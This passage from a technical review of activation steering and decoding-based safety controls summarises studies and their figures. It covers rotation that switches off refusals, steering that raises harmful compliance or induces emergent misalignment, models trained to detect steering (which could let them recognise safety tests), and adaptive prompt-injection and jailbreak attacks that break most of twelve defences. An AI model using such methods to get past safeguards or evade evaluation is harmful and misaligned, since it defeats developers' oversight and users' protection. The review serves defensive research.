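In the toxicity example, the plane is the whole space, b₁ is v and b₂ is (0.8, −0.6). Rotating (4, 3) to 90° gives (4, −3), which has a toxicity score of 0. Removal gave (1.12, −0.84), which points in the same direction but is less than a third as long. Rotating to 180° gives (−3, −4), which points directly away from toxicity. Adding larger and larger negative multiples of v to (4, 3) brings it closer to that direction, but it never reaches it.

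An adaptive version rotates only activations that already point at least partly towards b₁. Vu and Nguyen tested it on 104 harmful requests, using six open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, at every 10 degrees around the circle. As the angle changed, the models went from refusing to complying and back to refusing. When asked to create a hoax website, a Qwen2.5 model refused at 20°, complied at 200° and offered to build a responsible site about misinformation at 300°. Scores on general benchmarks mostly held up, although one of the smallest models did worse at about a third of the angles.

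These results show that the angle controls refusal, but they provide little evidence about whether rotation makes a model safer, because the unsteered models already gave almost no harmful answers to these requests. The clearest effect of rotation was to switch refusals off, which anyone with access to the activations could do.

### Shifting the odds of the next token

In *SafeInfer*, Banerjee, Layek and colleagues combine steering with a decoding control. They first add a safety vector, built from examples of harmful questions with safe answers, at a strength γ. Then they use a second model that they fine-tuned on about 100 harmful questions and answers.

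At each step, the method takes the higher of the two models' probabilities for each token and rescales the results to add up to 1. It multiplies this combined distribution, C, by a weight λ and subtracts it from the steered model's probabilities. In this invented example, the model is choosing the first word of its answer to a harmful request:

| Token | Steered model | Harmful model | C | Score, λ = 0.2 | Score, λ = 0.99 |
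|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Sure" | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.667 | 0.417 | −0.110 |
| "Sorry" | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.259 | 0.298 | 0.093 |
| "I" | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.074 | 0.085 | 0.027 |

"Sure" is still ahead of "Sorry" when λ is 0.2, but "Sorry" overtakes it when λ is above about 0.49. Banerjee and colleagues set λ to 0.99. If the two models agree completely, C is the same as the steered model's probabilities and the subtraction doesn't change the order of the tokens, so harmless questions should be affected much less.

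The harmful model is as large as the underlying one, so the method needs roughly twice as much computation per token. The developer also has to create this model and keep it from leaking.

Banerjee and colleagues tested the method on several lists of harmful questions, with GPT-4 judging whether each answer was safe. These are the attack success rates for three of the lists:

| Test set | Llama 2 alone | Steering only | Decoding only | Both | Mistral alone | Mistral with both |
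|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 20.0% | 14.6% | 1.9% | 2.7% | 65.0% | 21.5% |
| HEx-PHI | 49.1% | 23.6% | 5.5% | 3.6% | 59.1% | 34.6% |
| TechHazardQA | 43.0% | 45.6% | 8.9% | 6.1% | 72.4% | 48.3% |

On Llama 2, nearly all of the improvement came from the decoding stage. Steering alone made the model slightly worse on TechHazardQA, and on AdvBench, decoding alone did slightly better than both stages together. Mistral still gave unsafe answers to almost half of the TechHazardQA questions. The method did even better on a sixth list, HarmEval, but that result is weaker evidence because Banerjee and colleagues built both the safety vector and the harmful model from HarmEval questions.

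Steering also reduced the success rates of five known types of jailbreak on Llama 2, tested with AdvBench questions, from 29–52% to 0–7%. Refusals of harmless questions that sound dangerous rose only from 17.8% to 20.1%, compared with 80.3% under SafeDecoding, an earlier method. A steering strength (γ) of 0.5 worked best. Stronger steering led to more wrongful refusals and slightly more successful attacks.

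A developer can also use a small safety-trained model to guide what a large one writes, as in *Speculative Safety-Aware Decoding* (2025). This avoids retraining the large model, but the two models must share a vocabulary.

Fonseca, Bell and Stoyanovich (2025), in *Safeguarding Large Language Models in Real-time with Tunable Safety-Performance Trade-offs*, compared a decoding control, c-FUDGE, with their own simpler method, SafeNudge. Both use a probe that scores the answer as the model writes it. c-FUDGE gives zero probability to any candidate token that would push the score above a threshold τ. When the score passes τ, SafeNudge inserts a hidden sentence that reminds the model to be safe. It does this at most once per answer and doesn't change the probabilities.

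They tested both on 260 AdvBench requests, simulating attacks that had already got past the model's initial refusal. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model predicts a text, so it tends to rise as the writing becomes less fluent.

| | No safeguard | c-FUDGE | SafeNudge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers, Llama 3.1 8B | 55.4% | 45.4% | 25.0% |
| Unsafe answers, "uncensored" version | 82.7% | 73.8% | 72.3% |
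| Perplexity, Llama 3.1 8B | 5.4 | 20.2 | 6.6 |
| Time per token (no safeguard = 1) | 1 | 3.1 | 1.3 |
| Score on following instructions | 61% | 56% | 55% |

The paper's headline figure, a 30% reduction in successful jailbreaks, is a drop of 30 percentage points. SafeNudge prevented more than half of the unsafe answers from the ordinary model. It was much less effective on the uncensored version, probably because a reminder to be safe only works if the model has some safety training. Fonseca and colleagues trained the probe on the half of AdvBench they didn't use for testing, so the test requests were very similar to its training data.

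The tunable parameter is τ. In tests, the probe caught most jailbroken answers when τ was below about 0.8 and flagged few ordinary answers when τ was above about 0.2. Setting τ involves the same trade-off between missed jailbreaks and false alarms as setting a safety classifier's threshold, but a false alarm should do less harm here because the user still gets an answer.

### Forecasting where an answer is heading

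SafeNudge intervenes only after the answer looks unsafe. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, try to intervene earlier. Their method, BRT-Align, borrows from reachability analysis, which engineers use to work out which states of a robot or aircraft will lead to failure.

BRT-Align gives the text at each token a safety margin ℓ = 0.5 − c, where c is a classifier's estimate of the probability that the text so far is offensive. The value function V is the lowest margin from the current token to the end of the answer:

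V(z_t) = min ℓ(z_k), for k from t to T

Here z_t is the model's activation at token t, and T is the last token. Suppose the classifier would give the next four tokens probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. The margins are 0.4, 0.3, −0.2 and 0.1, so V is −0.2 at the first token. A negative value means that harmful text is coming, even though the text so far is harmless.

The rest of the answer isn't known while the model is generating it, so a small neural network predicts V from the current activation. Karnik and Bansal train this network on completed answers, working backwards and setting the value at each token to roughly the smaller of that token's margin and the next token's value. In a simpler version, they train it only on whether the answer ended up offensive.

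If the predicted V is above a set threshold, the filter does nothing. Otherwise, it tries random changes to the activation within a fixed radius and keeps the one with the highest predicted V. Karnik and Bansal call this a minimal intervention. The filter does leave apparently safe text alone and limit the size of each change, but it doesn't look for the smallest change that would be enough.

In tests on prompts that would otherwise have led to offensive answers, the main version of BRT-Align made 54% to 85% of the answers inoffensive, depending on the model. Two earlier methods did so for 12% to 48%.

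The monitor also raises many false alarms. For Llama 2, it caught 98.5% of unsafe answers but wrongly flagged 25% of safe ones. Llama 2 gave offensive answers to about 14% of the prompts in one test set. At that rate, 1,000 prompts would produce about 139 correct warnings and 215 false alarms. The steered answers tended to drift away from the prompt. One answer that the paper presents as a success includes a question about how you would feel "in the shoes of a 5000mm snowstorm".

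According to the theory, without intervention, an answer with a negative V is certain to become harmful and one with a positive V is not. This holds only if the model always picks its most likely token, whereas chatbots often choose among several. It also requires that one activation captures everything relevant about the conversation, that the network predicts V exactly and that the classifier correctly identifies harm.

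The last assumption seems the weakest. The classifier learned to recognise offensive language from tweets, so it could rate polite instructions for a serious crime as safe. It rated 99.2% of Falcon-7B's unsteered answers to one set of harmful instructions as safe, even though that model has no refusal training. The same classifier supplied the training labels and scored the results, so the tests can't reveal harms it misses.

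### Judging an agent by what happens next

For AI agents, which take actions as well as write text, a developer can define failure by its consequences. *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland and colleagues, 2025) does this for simulated driving and online shopping. The margin ℓ is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge in the driving test, and the budget minus the cart total in the shopping test.

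BRT-Align predicts what will happen if nobody intervenes. Pandya and colleagues instead ask whether any sequence of actions could still prevent failure:

V(z) = max over policies of min ℓ(s_t), for all later times t

A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and s_t is the state of the world at time t. In the shopping test, the agent has to get the cart below $50 and can remove at most five items before checkout. Suppose the cart totals $90 and its most expensive items are five that cost $9 each. Removing those five brings the total to $45. If the agent removes a $1 item first, the lowest total it can reach with its four remaining removals is $53. Removing the $1 item reduces the total but makes failure inevitable, and a guardrail that only checks the immediate result would miss this.

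The ReGuard guardrail is a small Llama model that estimates the value of each proposed action. If the value is positive, the action goes ahead. Otherwise, ReGuard chooses a replacement. When it needs to write text, it adds its safety scores to the token scores of the Llama model it was fine-tuned from, with an adjustable weight β, so it also works as a decoding control.

In simulated driving, ReGuard reached the goal safely 77.3% of the time. The rate was 39.5% for GPT-5, set to minimal reasoning and prompted to do the same job, and 85.2% for a controller with full information about the simulation. In the shopping test, ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts, the same as GPT-4o and two more than an untrained model of its own size, but we can't conclude much from eight carts.

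Pandya and colleagues also trained a version of Llama Guard, a widely used safety classifier, to recognise dangerous driving actions. It had the lowest crash rate because it ended the simulation whenever it detected danger, but it didn't get more cars to their destination. In a real car, refusing to act could cause a crash.

In theory, the filter is guaranteed to avoid failure if the value function is exact and the filter starts from a state where failure can still be avoided. The learned version, however, recognised only 56% of the actions from which its fallback policy could not recover, and 18.8% of the drives still ended in failure. Training also requires a reliable simulator and a fixed definition of failure, which are much easier to provide for a car avoiding obstacles than for an assistant that answers emails.

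### Circuit breakers

To build circuit breakers, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers*, trained a low-rank adapter on two sets of texts, one with harmful content and one with ordinary conversations. Each set has its own loss:

L_harmful = max(0, cos(r_old, r_new))

L_harmless = ‖r_old − r_new‖

Here r_old and r_new are the activations of the original and modified models for the same text. Their cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. Training therefore turns the activations for harmful text until they are at right angles to their old direction. In the toxicity example, moving (3, 4) to (4, −3) would reduce the first loss to zero. The second loss keeps activations for harmless text close to where they were.

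Training starts with all the weight on the first loss and gradually shifts to weighting the losses equally. A model with safety training usually refuses harmful requests, so the activations that Zou and colleagues wanted to disrupt rarely appear. To produce these activations, they trained on harmful answers without the requests that would have prompted them.

The tests used HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests, with no attack and under nine types of attack. The method cut the average success rate of these requests from 76.7% to 9.8% for Mistral 7B and from 38.1% to 3.8% for Llama 3 8B, while conversation quality barely changed. Adversarial training, which trains the model on known attacks, left Mistral's average at 31.7% and lowered its conversation score from 7.6 to 6.0.

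The adapter had not seen these attacks during training, which made the results look especially promising. However, Zou and colleagues had chosen some of its settings using a static test set from the same benchmark, and *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers* (Schwinn, 2024) soon argued that their robustness claims may have been too optimistic.

### Safety patches

*Patching LLMs Like Software* (Arif, Murugesan and colleagues, 2025) proposes fixing safety problems between major releases with a small downloadable patch. The patch consists of 50 learned vectors placed before the user's request, like a system prompt made of numbers instead of words. The model's weights don't change. For Llama 2 7B, each vector has 4,096 numbers, so the patch has 204,800, or about 0.003% of the model's size.

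To train a patch, the developer needs a second model that already behaves more safely. The developer first trains the patch to make the underlying model imitate the safer model's answers, then trains it on pairs of answers, one from each model, to make the safer answer more likely. Arif and colleagues drop pairs where the difference in safety is small or the safer answer is still harmful.

On Llama 2 7B, the patch reduced toxicity by 69%, compared with 73% for a low-rank adapter with 200 times as many trainable parameters. The patch added 2.5% inference overhead, while the adapter added 24%. These figures somewhat understate how efficient adapters can be, because a smaller one matched the patch with only about 12 times as many parameters, and developers can merge an adapter into the weights to remove the overhead. On 320 HarmBench requests, the patched models gave unsafe answers about as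 rarely as the safer models they had learned from.

Patches work much less well when combined. Arif and colleagues chose 120 prompts that each led the unpatched Llama 2 to write something toxic in at least one of 25 attempts. A toxicity patch reduced the share of prompts that did so to 43%, but averaging it with a patch for gender bias raised the share back to 100%. Training a second patch on top of the first resulted in 83%, and training a single patch on the two problems in turn, with some of the toxicity examples mixed back in, resulted in 58%. A company that releases a separate fix for each new problem would therefore have to retest the old fixes every time, and might have to retrain them.

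## How reliable are parametric controls, and what else do they change?

Even a single steering vector can fail, because new inputs differ from the examples used to create it. It can also affect behaviour that the developer did not intend to change.

### Does a vector work on new inputs?

Early studies of steering mostly reported average effects. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, looked at individual inputs instead. They took 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one trait, such as sycophancy, and built a vector for each set in Llama 2 7B and Qwen 1.5 14B. For each question, they subtracted the model's score for the other answer from its score for the answer that shows the trait, and repeated this at seven steering strengths. They define steerability as the slope of this difference against steering strength.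 A negative value means that the vector steers the model away from the trait.

If a vector has a steerability of 2 on half the questions and −1 on the other half, its average is 0.5, so it appears to work even though it has the opposite of the intended effect on half the questions. Tan and colleagues found that, on several of the datasets, steering went in the wrong direction for almost half of the inputs.

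The format of the questions explained part of the variation. Some vectors worked better when the answer that matched the trait was labeled A, and others when it was labeled B, even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the labels in the training data. On many datasets, most of the variation remained unexplained.

Steering vectors that worked on the original questions usually kept working when the system prompt or the user's prompt changed, though somewhat less well on average. They tended to transfer less well when the new prompt changed how the unsteered model behaved. This is a drawback for safety, because developers want steering most when a model is about to do something unusual. The tests covered only two models, and they used only multiple-choice answers, so they didn't measure how often a vector has the opposite of its intended effect in longer text.

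Later work has made bad vectors easier to spot. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) found that a vector is more reliable if the pairs of training examples differ in roughly the same direction, and if the activations for the two behaviours form clearly separate clusters. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) looks for further predictors, such as the distance between the clusters relative to the spread within them. A developer can calculate these measures before steering anything, but a poor score is only a reason to look for another vector.

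### Steering compared with asking

Developers can also tell a model what to do. *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) compared this with steering on 500 concepts, using Gemma 2 models with 2 and 9 billion parameters. The model had to work each concept into its answers to ordinary instructions. A language model then gave each answer separate scores of 0, 1 or 2 for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three, so a zero on any of them makes the overall score zero.

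Wu and colleagues also tested how well most of the methods detect a concept in a text. The detection score below is roughly the chance that a text with the concept ranks above one without it.

| Method | Steering score (0–2) | Detection score (0–1) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.894 | 0.929 |
| Low-rank adapter | 0.615 | – |
| ReFT-r1, a vector trained to detect and steer | 0.543 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.239 | 0.942 |
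| Sparse autoencoder | 0.165 | 0.695 |

A sparse autoencoder is a network that splits activations into thousands of features, each with its own direction. The usual steering vector, which is the difference between two average activations, detected concepts as well as any other method but steered poorly. A direction that makes a good probe may therefore still make a bad control. With every method, stronger steering also made models worse at following instructions.

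Prompting improved from about 0.71 on the smaller model to 1.07 on the larger one, while the steering methods barely improved or got worse. Current models are far larger than either, which probably favours prompting even more.

Sparse autoencoders scored low partly because the features were poorly chosen. *SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) chose features by their effect on the model's output and nearly tripled the score on the 9-billion-parameter model. That would bring it to roughly 0.4 or 0.6, depending on the layer, which is competitive with ReFT-r1 but far below prompting. *Steering LLMs?* (2026) also argues that sparse autoencoders can beat simple baselines.

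AxBench is weaker evidence about safety because nobody was trying to make the model drop the concept. A user can try to persuade a model to ignore its system prompt, but the user's messages can't remove a steering vector. Steering could therefore be worth adding to a prompt even if steering alone works less well than a prompt alone.

### An audit of harmful compliance

A developer might steer a model for reasons that have little to do with safety, such as making it more open or less likely to invent facts. In *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026) tested whether such steering affects how often models comply with harmful requests. They used Llama 2 7B, Gemma 7B and four Qwen 2.5 models with 3 to 32 billion parameters. They chose traits with no explicit link to refusal, such as sycophancy, openness, hallucination and self-awareness. They tested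 seven steering strengths, from −1.5 to 1.5, on harmful requests from a public benchmark. Each model received the requests unmodified and with two simple attacks based on fixed templates, and GPT-4o-mini judged the answers.

Qwen 14B normally complied with 4% of the harmful requests. Steering it towards self-awareness raised this to 42%, and adding a simple attack raised it to 80%. The attack alone probably succeeded at least 23% of the time, because the largest increase that Li and colleagues attribute to steering in any test is 57 percentage points.

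The 42% is also unusual. Steering typically changed the success rate by less than 15 points when there was no attack, though some traits added more than 30 points when combined with one. Other vectors made the models safer, by up to 50 points. The meaning of a trait was a poor guide to its effect. Steering towards sycophancy generally increased compliance, as one might expect, but so did steering towards self-awareness, while a vector for opposing LGBTQ rights reduced it.

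Li and colleagues think the cause is overlap with the model's refusal direction. Take the toxicity vector from earlier, v = (0.6, 0.8), and suppose the refusal direction is r = (−1, 0). Their cosine is −0.6, so adding v also pushes the model away from refusing. For the attack that showed the clearest pattern, this cosine explained 85% to 91% of the variation in how the vectors affected attack success in the five models with at least 7 billion parameters. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it explained only 2%.

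To test whether the overlap causes the problem, they removed it from each vector before steering:

v' = v − (v·r)r

In the example, v' is (0, 0.8), which has no refusal component left. If the overlap were the whole cause, removing it should eliminate the effect on attack success, but in the larger models the effect typically shrank by only 15% to 25%. For Qwen 14B under one attack, the average change fell from 20.6 to 17.4 points. Li and colleagues suggest that refusal involves more than one direction, or that later layers recreate the removed component. Either could be true, but measuring the overlap works much better for predicting which vectors are dangerous than removing it does for making them safe.

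Similarity between steering directions may not predict other side effects as well. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering affected 67 behaviours in three models, and found that this similarity explained at most 23% of the influence of one behaviour on another. The paper's forecasting method could rank the side effects and predict whether each behaviour would become stronger or weaker. A developer could use these forecasts to check the most likely problems before release.

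Vectors that reduce attack success also have drawbacks. The vector for opposing LGBTQ rights sharply increased refusals of harmless requests in the Qwen models, while the self-awareness vector reduced them. A model that appears safer may just be refusing more requests of every kind.

### Broader harm from a narrow vector

The audit used vectors for general traits, but Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, built theirs from the narrow task of writing insecure code. Earlier research had found that fine-tuning a model on insecure code can make it behave badly in unrelated areas, an effect called emergent misalignment. Cao and colleagues wanted to know whether steering could do the same without changing the weights.

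They fine-tuned each model on 6,000 examples of insecure code, ran the original and fine-tuned models on the same prompts, and averaged the difference in activations. They then added this difference, at a strength of 3, to a few middle layers of the original model while it processed the prompt and generated the first few tokens of its answer. The table shows how often each version gave answers that were both harmful and coherent on two sets of harmful requests, StrongREJECT (313 requests) and HEx-PHI (300).

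| Model | StrongREJECT: original | Fine-tuned | Steered | HEx-PHI: original | Fine-tuned | Steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.0% | 11.5% | 18.2% | 0.3% | 21.7% | 27.0% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 0.3% | 13.4% | 19.8% | 0.0% | 26.3% | 39.7% |
| Qwen 3.5 27B | 0.0% | 19.8% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 28.7% | 35.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 Coder 32B | 1.6% | 21.7% | 57.5% | 4.3% | 32.7% | 62.0% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 2.9% | 1.9% | 11.2% | 2.7% | 6.7% | 15.3% |
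| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.2% | 0.6% | 20.5% | 4.3% | 8.0% | 34.0% |

In every case, steering had a larger effect than the fine-tuning it came from. The exact rates are less certain than they appear in the table, because a separate test on Qwen 3.5 27B with the same strength and layers gave 33.6% on StrongREJECT instead of 23.3%.

As a control, Cao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen 3.5 27B with secure code. With the resulting vector, the model gave no harmful answers to the 613 requests, and all but one of its answers were coherent. The harm therefore depended on what the vector contained, not on disturbing the activations as such. But they cite an earlier study which found that even random vectors can weaken refusal, so deriving a vector from harmless data doesn't guarantee that it is safe. Another study they cite found that steering a model to produce a structured format such as JSON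 made jailbreaks more successful.

The practical risk is that a developer builds an ordinary vector from data that contains something harmful they haven't noticed, since few would deliberately deploy one made from insecure code. These tests also measure compliance with openly harmful requests, which is narrower than misalignment. The original research on emergent misalignment found models that still refused such requests but gave disturbing answers to open-ended questions.

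### Models that recover from steering

Large models can sometimes correct themselves while a steering vector is still active. In *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) asked five models to explain everyday tasks while steering them towards unrelated topics. In one case, the vector caused Llama 3.3 70B to drift from explaining how to calculate a probability to discussing body positions. The model then wrote that it had made a mistake and returned to the question. Its second attempt was much better but still included some irrelevant physics.

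Under steering, Llama 3.3 70B restarted in 7.4% of answers and improved in about half of those, a recovery rate of 3.8%. The four smaller models recovered less than 1% of the time. None of the models restarted in 7,892 answers without steering. A prompt asking Llama 3.3 70B to stop whenever it noticed itself going off-topic raised its recovery rate to 14.8%.

The model may detect the problem mainly from the text it has already written. When McKenzie and colleagues gave the unsteered model an off-topic opening, it corrected itself more often than the steered model did, and almost always successfully. But the earlier text doesn't fully explain how the steered model stayed on topic after correcting itself. Under the same steering, its output improved about twice as much after a natural correction as after an on-topic passage of equal length.

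A model could also recover from steering that a developer uses as a safeguard, since nothing marks a vector as helpful. Recovery is rare, at 3.8%, so this is a small problem compared with vectors that backfire on almost half of inputs. McKenzie and colleagues also tested vectors for irrelevant topics, not safety vectors. A model that recovers this rarely would have little protection against someone who tampers with its activations. Recovery can make a vector look weaker than it is, so it makes sense for testers to score the part of an answer before the correction separately.

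### Models that detect steering

Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their activations and to name the concept it represented. The training used 500 concepts, and the tests used 121 new ones. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors and named the concept 71.2% of the time, while Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. None of the seven models reported a vector when there wasn't one. Before training, no model detected more than about 8%.

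Detection also depends on how strong the vector is and how it was built. Gemma 2 9B detected almost nothing at a strength of 0.5 but more than 90% of vectors at 2. It was good at detecting vectors that pointed in similar directions to those in its training data, but it detected 9% or fewer of the vectors built with any of three quite different methods. It had learned to recognise one family of vectors, so someone could avoid detection by using another.

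Detecting a steering vector didn't help the models resist it. In a test that steered five models towards wrong answers to factual questions, the versions trained to detect steering gave the wrong answer 4 to 25 percentage points more often than the originals. This is partly because strong steering made the original models incoherent, while the trained models stayed fluent and gave the answer they were steered towards. The training also weakened safety. Without any steering, Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 1% of harmful requests before the training and 23% after it. Gemma 2 9B's score on a set of maths problems fell from 82.8% to 13%. Training a model to report steering is therefore a safeguard with serious drawbacks, at least with this method.

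The result matters more for safety tests, where researchers sometimes use steering to make a model less aware that it is being tested, so they can see how it would behave in normal use. A model that detects the steering may still recognise the test and adjust its behaviour. The low detection rates before training suggest that most current open models can't reliably detect steering. But the training took only four passes through a modest dataset, so testers should measure detection in the model they are testing before relying on steering to hide a test.

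### Steered states that no prompt can produce

Even if the model doesn't notice a steering test, the test may put it in a state that no user could produce with a prompt. Mishra, Khashabi and Liu (2026) prove in *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* that, under standard assumptions, a steered activation almost never exactly matches the activation for any prompt.

Prompts are sequences of tokens from a fixed vocabulary, so we could list them all. Each prompt produces one activation at a given layer and token, so the activations that prompts can produce are separate points in a continuous space. If a model had only three prompts, with activations 1, 2 and 4, adding 0.37 to any of them would give a number that no prompt produces. Adding 1 to the first would give the second, but a randomly chosen number has zero probability of being exactly 1.

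Real steering vectors aren't random, because developers calculate them from the model's own activations. To deal with this, Mishra and colleagues define a function of the model's weights Θ:

g(Θ) = ‖r'(Θ) − (r(Θ) + v(Θ))‖²

Here r is the activation before steering, v is the steering vector and r' is the activation for some other prompt. The function g is zero only if the steered activation exactly equals r'. For common types of language model, g is a real-analytic function of the weights, which roughly means that a power series describes it around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights with no volume. Mishra and colleagues construct weights for which g isn't zero, so it can't be zero everywhere. A model with randomly initialised weights therefore has zero probability of producing a steered activation that matches r', and earlier work suggests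 that ordinary training preserves this. Someone could design a vector to force a match at one token, but the activations would almost surely differ at the next.

They also searched for matching prompts in three models with about a billion parameters or fewer. The search algorithm recovered the original prompts from ordinary activations, but for steered activations it failed at the first token. The closest prompt it could build was usually the original, which produced the unsteered answer.

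The theorem rules out only exact matches between prompted and steered activations. Slightly different activations can lead to the same answer, and a prompt can also produce a similar answer without bringing the activations closer to the steered ones. When Mishra and colleagues put many examples of harmful answers in the prompt, the model began to comply, even though its activations moved further from the steered ones. The proof also doesn't account for the rounding that real computers do, although a test on a heavily rounded model gave similar results.

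The proof alone doesn't show that a model that fails under steering is safe from prompts. Comparing the two attacks gives more direct evidence. On Llama 3 8B, a simple prompt-based attack succeeded 92.8% of the time and steering succeeded 99% of the time. On a version that its developers had trained to withstand disturbances to its activations, the same prompt attack never succeeded, but steering still worked 91% of the time. A tester who relied on steering would have concluded that this version was almost defenceless. Other prompts might still succeed, but the result shows that steering can work far more often than a prompt attack on the same model.

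Steering remains a sensible test for models with public weights, because attackers can steer those models themselves. If users can reach a model only through text, testers also need to try prompts. This doesn't weaken the audit by Li and colleagues, because in that audit the developer applies the vector and the attacker only has to write a prompt.

### Smaller doses, conditions and caps

Supporters of steering can argue that many of these problems come from steering too strongly, and Cao and colleagues' results partly support this. In a separate test on Qwen 3.5 27B, the share of answers that were both harmful and coherent was 0.3% at a strength of 1, 8.6% at 2, 37.4% at 2.5, 12.8% at 3 and zero at 5. At a strength of 1, all the answers were coherent and only one was harmful. The zero at 5 isn't reassuring, because only four of the 313 answers were still coherent.

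A weak vector also does less of what the developer wants, and the test didn't measure any benefit to weigh against the harm. The right strength may depend on the setting, too. According to *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026), a strength calibrated in single-turn chat doesn't carry over directly to agents. A developer who finds a safe strength for a chatbot would have to recalibrate it before letting the same model use tools.

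Another approach is to steer only when necessary. *ALTSTEER* (2026) describes several ways to do this besides CAST, which uses a detector to switch steering on. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to how harmful the request looks and how close the model already is to refusing. AlphaSteer learns a change that should be close to zero for harmless inputs. ALTSTEER also steers the model towards a constructive alternative, so the user gets more than a refusal. Like CAST, these methods work only as well as they can tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

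These methods limit the side effects of refusal vectors, but they don't solve the problem in the audit, where the developer wants a trait such as openness in every ordinary conversation. The detector would then have to switch the vector off when a request looks harmful, and an attacker would try to make a harmful request look ordinary.

A third option is to change activations only when they move outside their normal range. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 characters and compared the activations with those of the models' normal assistant persona. They subtracted the average for the characters from the average for the assistant to get a direction they call the assistant axis. Models tended to drift away from the assistant end when users were emotionally vulnerable or pressed them to reflect on their own nature. In one simulated conversation,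 Llama 3.3 70B drifted until it encouraged a distressed user's suicidal thoughts.

Their solution, activation capping, sets a minimum score τ along the axis:

h' = h + max(0, τ − v·h)v

Suppose v = (0.6, 0.8) is now the assistant direction and the threshold τ is 4. An activation of (4, 3) scores 4.8, so capping leaves it unchanged. An activation of (1, 2) scores 2.2, so capping adds 1.8v and moves it to (2.08, 3.44), which scores exactly 4. Unlike ordinary steering, capping never pushes an activation past the threshold.

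Lu and colleagues report that capping reduced harmful and bizarre answers, including under jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character, without reducing the model's capabilities. Capping is the most promising of the three replies because it addresses both the size of the change and when to make it. But it targets harm that comes from a change of persona, and a model can also give dangerous technical help while keeping its assistant persona.

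The normal range also depends on the language. Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026), in *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, calculated the axis in 31 languages for Qwen3 32B. The cosine similarity between the English axis and the others ranged from 0.911 for Spanish to 0.378 for Swahili. English was the only language in which the model's default state lay above the threshold calibrated on English. In the other 30, capping at that threshold would alter ordinary answers, most of all in the languages with the least text online.

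Yoo and colleagues didn't test whether this makes the answers worse, but they found that ordinary steering towards the assistant end still works outside English. Across nine languages, it reduced harmful help under a role-play jailbreak from 51.1% to 22.9%, and strong steering along the English axis worked about as well as steering along each language's own axis. The direction therefore seems to transfer better than the threshold, which a developer may have to set separately for each language.

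## Do overlays hold against people who try to get past them?

Many of the success rates reported so far come from static test sets, whose prompts existed before the defence did. A real attacker can study the defence and adjust each attempt based on the result of the last.

### The case for adaptive attacks

Attackers can choose their attacks after a developer has released a defence. A static test set reverses this order because its prompts are fixed first. The developer may have trained the defence on those prompts or similar ones, and will often keep adjusting it until it blocks them. If a filter blocks all 500 prompts on a public list, we still know little about how it will handle a new prompt, especially one written to get past it.

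Static tests can still expose a weak defence. *Security Stress Test* (2026), by the research non-profit FAR.AI, reports that the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro failed 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model worked unchanged. If the model had blocked that jailbreak, though, that would have been only weak evidence that it was safe.

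Researchers had already faced the same problem with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small, deliberate changes. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes how leading conferences published many defences against such changes, which other researchers regularly broke with variants of simple, known attacks. In 2017, for instance, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner bypassed ten methods of detecting altered images. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images didn't help much. Generating new attacks against the classifier throughout its training helped more, but only against the kinds of attack used.

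Algorithms can find attacks on image models with little computation, and they do it better than people. Automated attacks on language models, however, are slow and unreliable, and skilled people often beat them. One well-known automated method needs 256,000 queries to produce a single 20-token attack string. Developers have therefore tended to test their defences on lists of old prompts, or on general-purpose automated attacks with small budgets. Nasr and colleagues consider this testing worse than what researchers did for image classifiers a decade ago.

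### Twelve defences

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, attacked 12 existing defences. Two, including circuit breakers, mainly target jailbreaks. They tested the other ten with prompt injection, in which someone plants instructions in an email, file or web page so that a model reading it acts against its user.

The defences fall into four families:

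- Prompting defences add wording that reminds the model of its task or warns it about untrusted text (Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching and RPO).
- Some developers train the model on examples of attacks (circuit breakers, StruQ and Meta SecAlign).
- Filters are separate classifiers that check the text going in or out (Protect AI's detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Google's Model Armor).
- Secret-knowledge defences run a hidden check that the attacker supposedly doesn't know about (Data Sentinel and MELON).

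There were also four kinds of attacker: three automated methods, which used gradients, reinforcement learning and search, and over 500 people in an online competition. For each defence, the researchers picked the attack they thought most likely to work and checked the successes by hand, because automated graders can be fooled too. They assumed the attacker had plenty of computing power, since they wanted to know whether a defence could be broken, not how much computing power that would take.

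Attack success rates were originally reported as near zero for most of the 12 defences, but most of the adaptive attacks succeeded over 90% of the time. The table gives examples from three of the families.

| Family | Defence | Earlier or static attacks | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Prompt Sandwiching | as low as 1% | over 95% |
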